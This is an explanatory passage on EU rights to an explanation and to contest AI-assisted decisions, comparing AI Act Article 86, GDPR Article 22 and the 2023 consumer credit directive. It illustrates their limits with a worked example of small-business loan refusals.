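The AI Act's right to an explanation is broader in one respect. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's text, covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even if an officer used her own judgement. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. An AlgoSoc article written shortly before the Act's adoption questioned how much this adds if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but argued that it could still be useful. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer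 organisation BEUC, recommends that explanations include the system's purpose and the specific data used, so that people can recognise a violation of their rights.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation but not to a new decision, so the applicant still has to persuade someone to change the outcome. The trader might learn, for example, that the bank used last year's turnover, and send in this year's accounts. If the officer who receives them cannot correct the figure or reverse the decline, the challenge has no effect. The officer also has to understand the output well enough to say which facts would matter, or the trader may send evidence that makes no difference to the score.

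The right to contest a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when the decision is solely automated. An applicant can therefore lose this right because an officer was meaningfully involved, even if the officer's judgement was poor. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit avoids this problem for the loans it covers. Consumers can ask for an explanation and a review whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person took part. Member states were due to apply the directive from November 2026.

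A right to contest also helps only those who use it. Suppose the 400 owners wrongly declined after the flood in the earlier example were all sole traders with a right to contest, and 10% used it. A reviewer who corrected 60% of the mistakes would help 24 owners, while a reviewer whose objections succeeded only 5% of the time would help two. Either way, the 360 owners who never complained would still have no loan unless the bank used the complaints to find the fault in its model.

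Applicants whose reviewer has no real power can still complain to a regulator or go to court. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), an Austrian government manual for businesses, says an explanation is often a prerequisite for claiming compensation or taking legal action. But a court case could easily cost a trader more than a small loan is worth, and the judgment may come long after the business needed the money.
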